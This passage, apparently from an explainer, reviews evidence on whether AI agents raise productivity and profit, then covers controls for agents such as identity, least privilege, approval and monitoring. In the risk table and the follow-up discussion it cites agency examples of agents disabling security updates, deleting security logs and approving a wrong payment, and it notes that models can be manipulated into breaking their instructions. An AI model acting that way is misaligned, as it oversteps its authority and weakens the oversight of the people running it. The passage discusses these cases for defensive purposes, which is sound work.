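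Code that passes review can still take a lot of work to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that began accepting agents' pull requests with similar projects that didn't, using data from January 2024 to November 2025. It separated 401 projects that showed no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used AI in their code editors.

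In the 401 projects, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In the 117 projects with earlier AI tools, commits rose by only 3% on average, and after six months they were about 35% below the level Agarwal and colleagues expected without agents. They conclude that agents add little speed where people already use AI. This doesn't hold everywhere, because the Microsoft study found a clear gain among engineers who had used AI for years, possibly because they used newer agents and a company can coordinate its reviewers more easily than a volunteer project can.

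Code quality got worse in both groups. A standard checking program gave about 18% more warnings of possible defects, though in the smaller group the increase could be due to chance. Its measure of complexity, or how hard the code is to follow, rose by 35% in the larger group of 401 projects and 43% in the smaller group of 117. But two months before the smaller group started using agents, its code was already more complex than that of the comparison projects, so agents can't have caused all of the difference.

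Complicated code costs money when somebody has to change it, which may be years later. The Microsoft study covers about four months and Demirer and colleagues' main estimates cover 30 weeks, so both capture the extra output but little of this later cost. If agents get better at working with complicated code, the cost may be smaller than it would be for people, but nobody has followed projects for long enough to know.

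### Little evidence outside software

Researchers have measured the effects of AI on other office work, but mostly with tools that advise people. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises the best-known studies, all of which tested assistants that suggest or write text, not agents. With these assistants, customer-support staff became 14% to 15% more productive on average, and novices became 34% more productive. Professionals finished writing tasks much faster, especially the less skilled ones. Consultants did better on some tasks and worse on others.

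Their results don't show what would happen if AI did the same work alone, because employees could ignore a bad suggestion before it reached the customer. The large gain for novices also depends on the company employing novices. Replacing them with an agent could save more in wages, but the company would lose whatever they add by spotting the agent's mistakes.

Demirer and colleagues list further studies in law, entrepreneurship and general office work, and most estimates of the productivity gain fall between 15% and 50%. In one study on their list, a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, the AI itself interviews job applicants by voice. This is closer to an agent that acts, but the experiment doesn't involve payments or changes to a company's accounts.

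For back-office work, the evidence is weaker still. The comparison of legal invoice reviews found that language models were far faster and cheaper than people at checking an invoice, but it timed only that step. A finance department also handles disputed bills, chases missing documents and corrects wrong payments. *Bank-World* tested whether agents could complete whole tasks correctly in simulated banks, but not whether a department that used them would get more done. There is no good measurement of what agents add in accounts, procurement or human resources once a company counts the work of checking and correcting them.

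The software studies have a similar gap. They compare people who have agents with people who don't, and none varies how many of the same agent's actions a person must approve. The closest evidence is the difference between interactive and autonomous agents in Demirer and colleagues' data, but those tools do different work, and people still review the autonomous agents' pull requests before merging them. A company that sees a 24% gain from agents therefore can't tell how much of that gain it would lose by requiring more approvals.

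A company could test the value of manager approval on routine payments. It could randomly send half of an agent's proposed payments to a manager and let the other half go through automatically, with a low spending limit on both. Someone who doesn't know which payments went to the manager would then check a sample from each half. The company could estimate the review cost, *c*, from the manager's time, and the harm prevented by approval from the difference in losses between the two halves. Rare mistakes might not show up in the test, so the company should keep approval for large payments in the meantime.

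## Do the gains reach the company's accounts?

Extra output adds to a company's profit only if it lowers costs or brings in more sales. Most people who use AI at work say it makes them more productive, but most companies report no effect on profit. Companies' own figures are a poor guide, because companies can easily leave out part of the cost and have difficulty knowing what would have happened without AI. Almost all company-level research covers AI in general, without separating agents from chatbots and other tools.

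### McKinsey's 2026 survey

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Just over a third worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy to correct for differences in response rates. This wouldn't correct the results if people with a strong interest in AI were more likely to answer.

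| What respondents reported | Share in 2026 | Comparison with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has improved their own productivity | 80% | |
| AI helps them make better decisions | 50% | |
| AI has added something to their organisation's EBIT | 37% | About the same |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of EBIT and has brought "significant" value | About 6% | About the same |
| Operating costs, including tokens, have constrained the use of AI | 20% | |
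| AI contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year | 14% | 32% had expected this |

The 37% includes organisations where AI added very little. A company can also reach the 5% threshold with a fairly small gain. With revenue of $1 billion and EBIT of $100 million, it would need AI to add $5 million, which is about 0.6% of its costs. McKinsey's conclusions about its "high performers" depend on only 92 respondents, who reported this much and also called the value significant. The survey's samples are also too small to show clearly whether the share reporting any effect on EBIT rose or fell by two or three percentage points.

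Respondents report savings more often when McKinsey asks about one department at a time. Among those whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had lowered costs there, though 28% put the reduction at 10% or less. A saving in one department may be too small to notice in the company's total, or spending on AI elsewhere may cancel it out.

EBIT can also stay flat when AI works well. If every company in an industry cuts the cost of handling an invoice, competition may force them to lower prices, so that customers get most of the gain. The flat 37% is therefore good evidence that few additional companies are earning more from AI, but weaker evidence that AI isn't making companies more productive.

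Other surveys by consultancies have found similar results. ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* reports that 56% of the chief executives PwC surveyed had seen no significant financial benefit from AI. About a third reported either higher revenue or lower costs, and one in eight reported both.

### Surveys by economists and central banks

Economists have tried to survey more typical companies. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, covers around 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the survey is representative, and teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?* reports that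 about 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% had seen no gain in productivity over the past three years. Even executives who use AI regularly may not use it much, since the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

A survey of American finance chiefs, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, gives a more positive result. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* puts the average gain in labour productivity from AI at 1.8% in 2025. The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to, because the average would also be 1.8% if nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 18%. The surveys cover different countries and periods, so this is only one way to reconcile them, but it would mean that a few companies account for most of the gain.

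Spending is just as uneven. The median firm in the finance chiefs' survey expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, while the mean was $8.3 million. The median firm has 118 employees, so $35,000 is roughly $300 per person, enough for a modest subscription each. An analysis published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes adoption as "broad but shallow", with most of the money going to items such as subscriptions and services. Most companies have therefore not made the kind of investment that would noticeably change their profit.

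These surveys have an advantage over McKinsey's because central banks and universities don't sell AI or advice on using it. But the figures are still executives' estimates. Payroll and accounting records are more reliable, and a few researchers have linked them to the use of AI. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed the workers in late 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents.

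For agents, the closest evidence is Chen and Stratton's study of work records at 718 firms, which found that firms produced more code but did not complete tasks significantly faster. The study measures work, not profit. To measure the effect on profit, researchers would need to know when each company gave its agents authority, how much it spent on them and on reviewing their work, and how its costs changed compared with those of similar companies that waited. Companies hold this information but have little reason to publish it, especially if the result is disappointing.

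### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, develops technology for connecting AI agents. In August 2025 it published a report claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers and websites turned this into a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the report contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares that week.

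The NANDA report's claim has very little evidence behind it. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, says NANDA cited interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, but gave no information about who these people were. Fortune (2025) described the sample differently, as 150 interviews, 350 employees and 300 public deployments. The NANDA report called its figures "directionally accurate" and said they came from individual interviews, not official company reporting.

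Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, found only one figure that might support the headline. NANDA reported that 5% of organisations had "successfully implemented" custom AI tools, and defined success as a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a small benefit would not count as a success, so even a 95% failure rate would not mean that 95% of organisations got nothing.

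The 5% may not be a success rate for pilots either. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, points out that it is unclear which group each percentage in NANDA's chart refers to. About 20% of organisations had piloted a custom tool. If the 20% and the 5% are both shares of all organisations, the failure rate for pilots is 75%. The same chart shows 40% of organisations successfully using general-purpose language models.

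Kahn notes that NANDA is developing an alternative to current methods and could benefit if companies believed those methods were failing, though he found no sign that this had skewed the results. Raynovich's own database lists more than 130 companies that report gains from AI, but he admits that he looked for successes. Neither collection can show what share of projects pay off.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, published the same number in highlights of its 2025 conference, which say that finance chiefs "report" that 95% of generative AI initiatives are failing. If that figure also comes from NANDA, readers may mistake one weak claim for two independent findings. The 95% figure is too weak to help a company decide whether to invest in agents, but the evidence for high success rates is no better.

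### The claim of an 18-fold rise in spending

Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer said at the company's October 2026 conference that only one AI project in five succeeds. According to ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI to balance value*, he added that companies are spending 18 times more to get that one success than they did two years earlier. He could mean a company's total spending on AI or its spending per successful project, which can grow at very different rates.

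Another Gartner analyst, Alicia Mullery, said that the average number of AI use cases per organisation rose by 400%, or to five times as many, between 2024 and 2025, according to IT Brew's *Few CIOs seeing transformational value from AI investments*. Suppose a company went from five projects to 25, its success rate stayed at one in five, and each project now costs 3.6 times as much.

| | Two years ago | Now | Growth |
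|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 5 | 25 | 5 times |
| Cost per project | $100,000 | $360,000 | 3.6 times |
| Total spending | $500,000 | $9,000,000 | 18 times |
| Successful projects | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Spending per successful project | $500,000 | $1,800,000 | 3.6 times |

The company's total spending has risen 18-fold, but its spending per success has risen only 3.6-fold. At a constant success rate, spending per success would rise 18-fold only if the average project cost 18 times as much. A company that went from testing chatbots to running agents across several departments could see such an increase, but it seems too large for a typical company.

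The claim also leaves out what the successful projects earn. Spending 18 times as much on a project that earns 30 times as much would be a good decision. Until Gartner publishes the spending, the number of successes and the gains for both years, the figure is evidence that AI budgets have grown quickly, but not that returns have collapsed.

News reports can change the meaning of even careful survey results. Gartner (2026) reports that 58% of leaders saw "some positive value" from AI, but ITPro describes the 58% as having a positive return on investment, which would require the value to exceed the cost. NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* makes the opposite mistake by counting only the 13% of 2,002 surveyed technology leaders who saw "significant or transformational value". A company can earn a decent return without describing it as transformational.

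### Why companies misjudge their returns

Most reported returns depend on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken, or what it would have cost, without AI. Software developers in METR's 2025 trial got this wrong even for their own tasks. They thought AI had saved them time, but the tasks had taken longer with it. Executives have a harder time estimating AI's effect on EBIT, because prices, demand and staffing also change.

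Survey respondents have often chosen or managed the projects they are judging. In McKinsey's survey, 654 of the 1,490 people who described their own use of AI were top executives. Only 31% of executives and senior managers reported any strain from AI, such as more stress or too much AI output, compared with 47% of the people below them. The people who check and correct the work may therefore see problems that their managers miss. Finance chiefs, who usually don't run the projects, can be more sceptical. At Gartner's 2025 conference, one of its analysts said that finance chiefs reported productivity gains at 74% of organisations but a real return at only 11%, according to Computer Weekly. Project owners aren't always optimistic, though. Gartner (2026) found that only 39% of technology leaders were confident that their current AI investments would improve financial performance.

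Survey sponsors can bias results in either direction. A company that sells agents benefits from reports of high returns, while one that sells help with AI projects benefits from reports that most projects go wrong. Infosys sells such help, and CIO Dive reports its finding that two-thirds of senior executives said their organisations struggled to measure the return from AI. McKinsey finds low returns for most companies and much better ones for those that redesign their work, a service it sells. These findings may well be right, but a buyer should give more weight to surveys whose sponsors have nothing to sell.

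Failed projects also tend to disappear from the figures. IT-Online's *Businesses still battle to scale AI* (2026) covers a Gartner survey of 1,303 people in which "high performers" reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Gartner defines high performers partly by whether they regularly reassess projects and stop or cut back the weak ones. Suppose a company starts 100 projects of equal size, 40 of which pay off, and closes 50 of the failures. If it counts only the projects still running, its success rate is 80%, which leaves out the money it spent on the closed projects. Closing them was sensible, and the company may be better at managing AI, but another company can't use the 80% to judge how likely a new project is to succeed. TechInformed adds that Gartner's public release doesn't define how large a positive return has to be.

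Even when AI saves time, the company may not earn anything from it. ITPro reports that Gartner found people put only 21% of the time they saved into more innovative work, and only 3% of organisations reached the cost savings they wanted through higher productivity. People may spend the other 79% of the saved time on ordinary work that the company needs. But if a hundred people each save half an hour a day, no job becomes unnecessary, and the wage bill stays the same unless the company reorganises the work.

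Payroll savings can also disappear when a company changes whom it employs. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment from AI. Routine clerical jobs were declining while relative demand for skilled technical staff was growing. A company that replaces two clerks with one engineer may not reduce its payroll.

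Gartner argues that staff cuts "do not create return" and only make room in the budget, according to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value*. But if the company still gets the same work done equally well, the cuts do increase profit. Gartner's advice makes more sense as a warning that cuts may reduce the amount or quality of the work, as Klarna discovered with its customer service.

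Licence costs are easy to count because they are billed, but other costs are more likely to go uncounted. Token costs depend on how many steps an agent takes, so a company can't know them exactly in advance. Gartner (2026) found that only 44% of organisations had adopted financial limits or dedicated cost management for AI. In the survey IT-Online covers, 11% of organisations didn't know what their own department had spent on AI in 2025. In the NDTV article, 51% of technology leaders expected AI to raise the total cost of owning and running their technology.

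Review and rework rarely appear as separate costs, because salaried staff do them. The security department may pay for the controls while the department that uses the agent reports the savings. Rare losses are the easiest to miss. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. But in any given year, about 99 out of 100 companies with such an agent will have no such loss, and they will overstate their return if they count only losses that have already happened.

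### The same saving, restated

Suppose a company gives AI agents to 100 employees, who report that they each save four hours a week. They work 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time costs $80. The reported saving is worth $1,472,000 a year. Subtracting $200,000 for licences leaves $1,272,000, a return of 636% on the cost of the licences.

Now suppose that employees save only half as much time as they think, and that each spends an uncounted hour a week reviewing and correcting the agent's work. The company also pays $100,000 a year for controls and expected losses.

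| | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | | $1,472,000 |
| Licences | −$200,000 | $1,272,000 |
| Half of the reported saving | −$736,000 | $536,000 |
| One hour a week of review and rework | −$368,000 | $168,000 |
| Controls and expected losses | −$100,000 | $68,000 |

The $68,000 is a return of about 10% on the full cost of $668,000. These amounts are illustrative, and no study shows that people typically save exactly half the time they estimate. If people really saved four hours and costs stayed the same, $804,000 would remain, a return of about 120%. If they saved only 1.8 hours, the company would roughly break even. The result therefore depends most on the estimate of time saved, which is usually the least reliable number in the calculation.

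The $68,000 net gain may not show up in EBIT. After review and rework, the agents save each employee one hour a week, worth $368,000 across the company. Licences, controls and losses cost $300,000. To break even, the company has to turn about 82% of the freed time into lower wage costs or additional profit. If it converts only half, EBIT falls by $116,000, even though employees correctly report that the agents save them time.

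The two versions of the return also lead to different decisions about control. A manager who believes the $1,272,000 figure could double the $100,000 for controls and expected losses without much affecting the result, but may see no need to. A manager who accepts the $68,000 figure would lose money by doubling it, unless the extra controls reduced losses or review time. The most tempting cost to cut is the $368,000 for review and rework, which is more than five times the $68,000 gain. Letting the agents act without review would avoid part of that cost but raise the expected losses.

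### Late returns or no returns?

The returns from AI agents may come later, which is the best argument against reading too much into these disappointing figures. A company that adopts a major new technology first has to retrain people, redesign its processes and connect its systems. This work costs money immediately, and accountants usually record it as an expense even though it may be useful for years. Measured productivity therefore dips or grows slowly at first, then rises when the new processes start to produce returns. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart.

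Suppose a company spends $500,000 a year for two years reorganising its accounts department around agents, then saves $800,000 a year. It is $1 million behind after the second year but $600,000 ahead after the fourth. For the first two years, its accounts look the same as those of a company that spends the same amount and never saves anything.

There is some evidence that reorganising matters. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But McKinsey chose the high performers by their results, so the survey can't show whether redesign raised profits or whether companies already doing well could better afford it. Gartner says that value from past technologies also grew faster once organisations redesigned their work. In its survey of 203 chief executives and other senior leaders,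 44% struggled to demonstrate financial returns from AI, yet 75% planned to invest more in technology.

Executives generally expect better returns soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the American finance chiefs expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026 alone. These forecasts are weak evidence for a J-curve, because people who have already spent money on AI have a motive to be optimistic about it, and earlier forecasts have been wrong. McKinsey's respondents had expected more than twice as many workforce reductions for the past year as they later reported.

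The delay is more plausible for agents than for chatbots. Many large companies began using agents at scale only in the past year, so they have had little time to reorganise around them. Ordinary chatbots need much less reorganisation, and companies have had several years to benefit from them.

Some people argue that it is too early to look for the gains in the accounts. Gartner (2026) tells finance chiefs that value often appears first in better decisions, faster adaptation and a more capable organisation. This may be true, but a manager could make the same claim about almost any unprofitable project. Better decisions should eventually lead to fewer bad purchases or more sales, and the company can specify in advance which it expects.

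Better data could separate a delay from a permanent absence of returns.

| What to measure | If returns are delayed | If there are no returns |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of handling one invoice or customer case, including review and rework | Starts falling before profit rises | Doesn't fall |
| Profit by number of years since the company reorganised | Improves as the years pass | Doesn't improve |
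| Departments that reorganised early, compared with similar ones that waited | The early ones pull ahead | No lasting difference |
| Spending on retraining and redesign | Falls once the new process works | Continues, or the company abandons the project |

The cost of handling one invoice is an especially useful measure because it can also show gains that go to customers. If that cost falls but profit doesn't rise, the company may be passing the savings on through lower prices.

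McKinsey already has some of the data needed to test whether the gains are delayed. 552 people answered its survey in both 2025 and 2026, and it used their answers to check its results on staff numbers. It could also report whether more of those whose organisations were already scaling AI in 2025 now see an effect on EBIT. If not, the case for a delay becomes weaker, though two years may still be too short for the largest projects.

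A company can run a stricter test on itself. Before deploying an agent, it could set a target, such as cutting the full cost of processing an invoice from $4 to $3 within 18 months, and have the finance department measure the result. Without a target and a deadline, managers can explain any bad year as the temporary dip in the J-curve. The company could also start with half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest.

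## Which controls do agents need, and how many companies have them?

Controls are among the costs that companies most easily leave out when they calculate the return from agents. Companies already manage access for employees and ordinary software, but many of their tools work poorly for agents. Surveys suggest that only a minority of companies have a full set of controls for agents. Nearly all of this evidence is managers' own assessments, and much of it comes from businesses that sell controls or advice.

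### Five groups of risk

Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the guidance on 1 May. The examples below are the agencies' own, and the last column lists the controls that address them most directly.

| Risk group | Example | Most relevant controls |
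|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person who asked. | Separate identity, least privilege |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks its permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer. | A permission check for every request, isolation |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts. | Approval, fixed limits, rollback |
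| Structure | Agents keep handing each other an unclear task until they overload the system. | Usage limits, isolation, a way to stop them |
| Accountability | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused the error. | Shared logs, a named owner |

The groups overlap. In another of the agencies' examples, a user outside the IT department asks an agent that installs software updates to delete some security logs as well. The agent deletes them, which looks like bad behaviour, but it could do so only because the company had given it write access to every file. Narrower access would have prevented the damage however the agent responded to the request.

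*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises guidance from security specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They conclude that a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, is not a security control. They write that "the model is never the control", because a model can fail to follow its instructions or be manipulated into breaking them. AWS sells security services, but the argument holds whether or not a company buys them.

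The six agencies recommend more than 100 practices without ranking them by cost or by how much harm they prevent. A company that can't afford them all has to set its own priorities.

### A separate identity and temporary keys

Giving each agent its own identity lets a company see which agent acted and withdraw that agent's access without locking anyone else out. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that if an agent works through an employee's account, the log may show that the account opened a system, but not whether the employee or the agent did it.

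NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by the US government's standards institute, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents as a common pattern. Companies also install agents on staff computers with the employee's full access. Both are quick ways to get an agent working. The post draws on public comments and industry discussions, so it is good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how many companies have them.

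The six agencies advise companies to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent that isn't in it. The main cost is staff time. If a company has 200 agents and someone spends half an hour each quarter checking each one's owner and access, the checks take 400 hours a year.

Account systems for employees are designed for people who join through the personnel department, stay for months or years, and can confirm a login on their phone. An agent may exist for only a few minutes, and some agents start others to help them, so a company that creates accounts by hand will struggle to keep up.

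Keys that expire quickly limit the harm from theft. Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that one program presents to another to get access. As NIST points out, such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. If a thief copies a key at a random point in its life and nobody notices, a key that lasts a year will work for another six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for one that lasts 15 minutes.

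Companies can already give agents temporary access. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a person or company give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that can expire after a set time. Another standard ties the token to a secret that the program must prove it holds, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But if the service that issues the tokens fails, every agent that relies on it stops working.

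### Least privilege

Least privilege limits the harm from both mistakes and intruders, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. An agent that matches invoices needs to read invoices and purchase orders and to propose payments, but not to change suppliers' bank details.

To enforce this, the AWS and SANS specialists consider it especially important to have a separate program that checks every tool call and blocks it unless a rule allows it. They would also filter data before it reaches the model, so that an agent working for an employee never receives a record the employee isn't allowed to see. This is safer than instructing the model not to reveal the record.

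These rules are harder to write for agents than for fixed programs. A programmer can list the records a script will use, but NIST warns that an agent may try several ways to reach its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. If the rules are too narrow, the agent fails at legitimate work and somebody has to investigate, but rules that are too broad provide little protection.

Permissions written for employees are usually too broad for agents. A company can give an accounts clerk access to the whole finance system and rely partly on the clerk's judgement and on the limit to what one person can do in a day. An agent with the same access can make far more changes before anyone notices.

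Some kinds of access are much riskier together than alone. The AWS and SANS specialists advise against giving one agent all three of the following: sensitive data, a way to communicate outside the company, and exposure to untrusted content. An invoice agent that reads suppliers' PDFs, searches the company's accounts and sends emails could easily have all three. The company could have one agent read the PDFs and pass only the amount, date and supplier number to another. This costs more to build, and the company has to check what passes between the two agents. For an agent that handles payments, the extra work is probably worthwhile.

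### Approval for consequential actions

Approval is most useful for actions that are expensive or impossible to reverse. The six agencies want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. When an agent reports high confidence, the AWS and SANS specialists would let low-impact actions run unattended but still send high-impact ones to a person.

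The total cost of review is the cost of each review multiplied by the number of requests, and too many requests also make the reviews worse. NIST compares the problem to login prompts on a phone. People who receive many of them sometimes approve one that an attacker triggered, just to stop the prompts.

Approval systems for employees work reasonably well because an employee might submit only a few expense claims a month. An agent could generate that many requests in a minute. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of approvals. For example, a manager could approve a plan to read 40 invoices and email three suppliers, and the software would block any other action. The manager makes one decision instead of 43, but has to understand the whole plan.

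### Logs and monitoring

Logs help a company find the cause of a mistake, correct the affected records and prevent the mistake from happening again, though they rarely prevent it the first time. A useful log entry identifies the agent, the person or department responsible for it, the tool it used and the information it retrieved. The six agencies advise companies to deny agents write access to the logs and to hold any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

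Ordinary business software might record only that a payment went out. To explain a payment made by an agent, a company may also need the documents the agent read and the instructions it received from other agents. The agencies warn that these logs become very large and much of their content is repetitive or useless for oversight. The company therefore pays for storage and for people who can find the relevant entries. It also has to protect the logs, which may contain confidential documents.

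Monitoring can limit harm while an agent is still running. A monitoring program compares the agent's actions with fixed rules or with its normal behaviour, and raises an alarm or pauses the agent when something looks wrong. Programs designed to watch employees can misread normal agent behaviour. For example, a coding agent that starts many processes at once may look like an intruder.

The AWS and SANS specialists recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before adjusting the alarms. Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents are running during that time. A company could require approval for more of an agent's actions in its first month and relax the requirement once the monitoring works. This fits the six agencies' advice to increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages.

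False alarms can easily become the largest cost. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A program that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions raises about 1,009 alarms. Fewer than one in 100 of these is real, and checking them all at three minutes each takes about 50 hours of staff time a day. If the program flags only 0.01% of harmless actions, it raises about 19 alarms, which take roughly an hour to check. Companies should ask a vendor how often its product raises false alarms, as well as how many problems it catches.

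### Spending limits, stopping and rollback

The joint guidance doesn't discuss spending limits for agents. Its closest recommendation is to limit agents' use of computing resources and interrupt tasks that run too long, but the same idea works for payments and token bills. A limit per payment isn't enough by itself. If an agent can make 200 payments a day of up to $5,000 each, the company could lose $1 million in a day. A daily limit of $50,000 would cap the day's loss at that amount.

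Spending limits are cheap to run, but they delay legitimate payments on busy days. Many companies check employees' spending against a monthly budget, which is too slow for an agent that can spend the whole budget in an afternoon. The payment system or AI provider therefore has to block spending when the agent reaches the limit.

Being able to stop an agent limits how long any failure can last. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend cutting off a misbehaving agent in several ways at once, including withdrawing its credentials, suspending its sessions and blocking outgoing traffic. They also propose measuring how many minutes a weakness stays open before controls contain it.

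Suppose a faulty agent changes ten customer records a minute. If someone notices after an hour and needs another 20 minutes to find a colleague who can withdraw its access, the agent will have changed 800 records. An automatic stop after two minutes would limit this to 20. But automatic stops sometimes halt an agent that is working properly. They can also leave a job half finished, such as a payment that the bank has made but the accounts don't show, so a company needs a procedure for fixing these.

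Rollback limits the lasting damage by returning the agent to an earlier version that worked or restoring the records it changed. A company needs to be able to do both, since fixing the agent doesn't repair the data. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage the agent's credentials can't access. Otherwise, one mistake could destroy both the records and their backups.

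Backups require storage and regular tests, and ordinary backups can be a clumsy way to undo an agent's work. If a company restores its customer database from last night's backup, it removes the agent's errors but also every correct change that staff made today. A record of each change, with the old value and the agent responsible, lets the company reverse only the incorrect changes.

### NIST's unfinished standards

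NIST is working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 responses. The project would look at ways to trace each action to an agent, and then to the person who gave it permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

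In September the institute finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST (2026)). On 27 October it published ten principles for agent identity systems, presented in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth (2026)). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for a distinct identity for every agent, minimal and temporary access, human involvement when more is at stake, and records that the agent can't alter. The joint guidance is similar. This agreement is reassuring, but both sets of advice build on the same established security principles, so it isn't independent proof that the controls work.

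NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans to demonstrate working systems with commercial products and then publish a detailed practice guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme for a talk on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned.

Some critics want NIST to do more for companies that agents harm. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's advice on rogue agents leaves the victims unprotected.

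Companies can stop sharing passwords with agents before the practice guide is published. NIST says they can already issue temporary, narrowly limited credentials, and South, Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissana (2025) also recommend applying existing identity standards to agents. The missing standards are a bigger obstacle when an agent belongs to a customer. A shop can't easily tell whether a person or an agent is using a customer's account, and it can't control how the agent stores the password.

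### How many companies say they have controls

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and published the results in January 2026. Gartner's figures are from the second quarter of the year. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* reports survey results from Kiteworks, a data-security vendor. TechInformed covers a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, for Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities.

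| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% report a mature governance model for agents |
| Gartner | 14% of technology chiefs in India and Asia-Pacific have governance for agents in place |
| Kiteworks | 63% can't enforce limits on what agents may be used for |
| Kiteworks | 60% can't quickly stop a misbehaving agent |
| Kiteworks | 55% can't isolate AI systems from the wider network |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 82% had AI agents they didn't know about |
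| Cloud Security Alliance | 65% had an incident related to agents in the past year |

These figures fit the general impression that controls are weak. So does Avanade's survey, in which 87% of managers wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. But Deloitte and Gartner sell advice, Kiteworks sells security software, and Token Security paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey. All four can gain if companies worry about their controls, and there is no comparable survey by a disinterested body to check the figures against.

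The word "mature" also leaves much to the respondent's judgment. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear boundaries on an agent's decisions, real-time monitoring and complete audit trails. A company with strict permissions and spending limits but no real-time monitoring could reasonably answer either way. The roughly 80% without mature governance therefore include companies that have some controls.

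Kiteworks asked about particular abilities, which is more informative, but the results still depend on the wording. It found that 60% of companies couldn't quickly stop a misbehaving agent, while 21% of companies in a VentureBeat survey said they couldn't stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. Stopping an agent's spending may be easier than stopping everything it does, and the two surveys covered different companies.

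Comparing planned use with present controls is a common way to show the gap, but subtracting one figure from the other is meaningful only if both describe the same group. In Deloitte's survey, 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, and 21% had mature governance. Gartner also found 74% planning to deploy agents within a year, but its 14% figure for governance covers technology chiefs in one part of the world.

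Even within one survey, the comparison can mislead, because a company that plans to deploy agents next year has time to prepare. The relevant figure is the share of companies with agents today that also have controls today, which Deloitte's headline figures don't show. Suppose that 30 out of 100 companies use agents and 21 have mature governance. If all 21 are among the 30 users, 70% of the users are prepared. If governance is equally common among users and non-users, only 21% of the users are.

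The 82% figure for unknown agents is more worrying because those agents already exist. Still, a company with one forgotten test agent counts the same as one with 500 unknown agents connected to customer data. Companies that search carefully are also more likely to find unknown agents, so a well-run company may look worse than one that never checked.

### Evidence from breaches and counts

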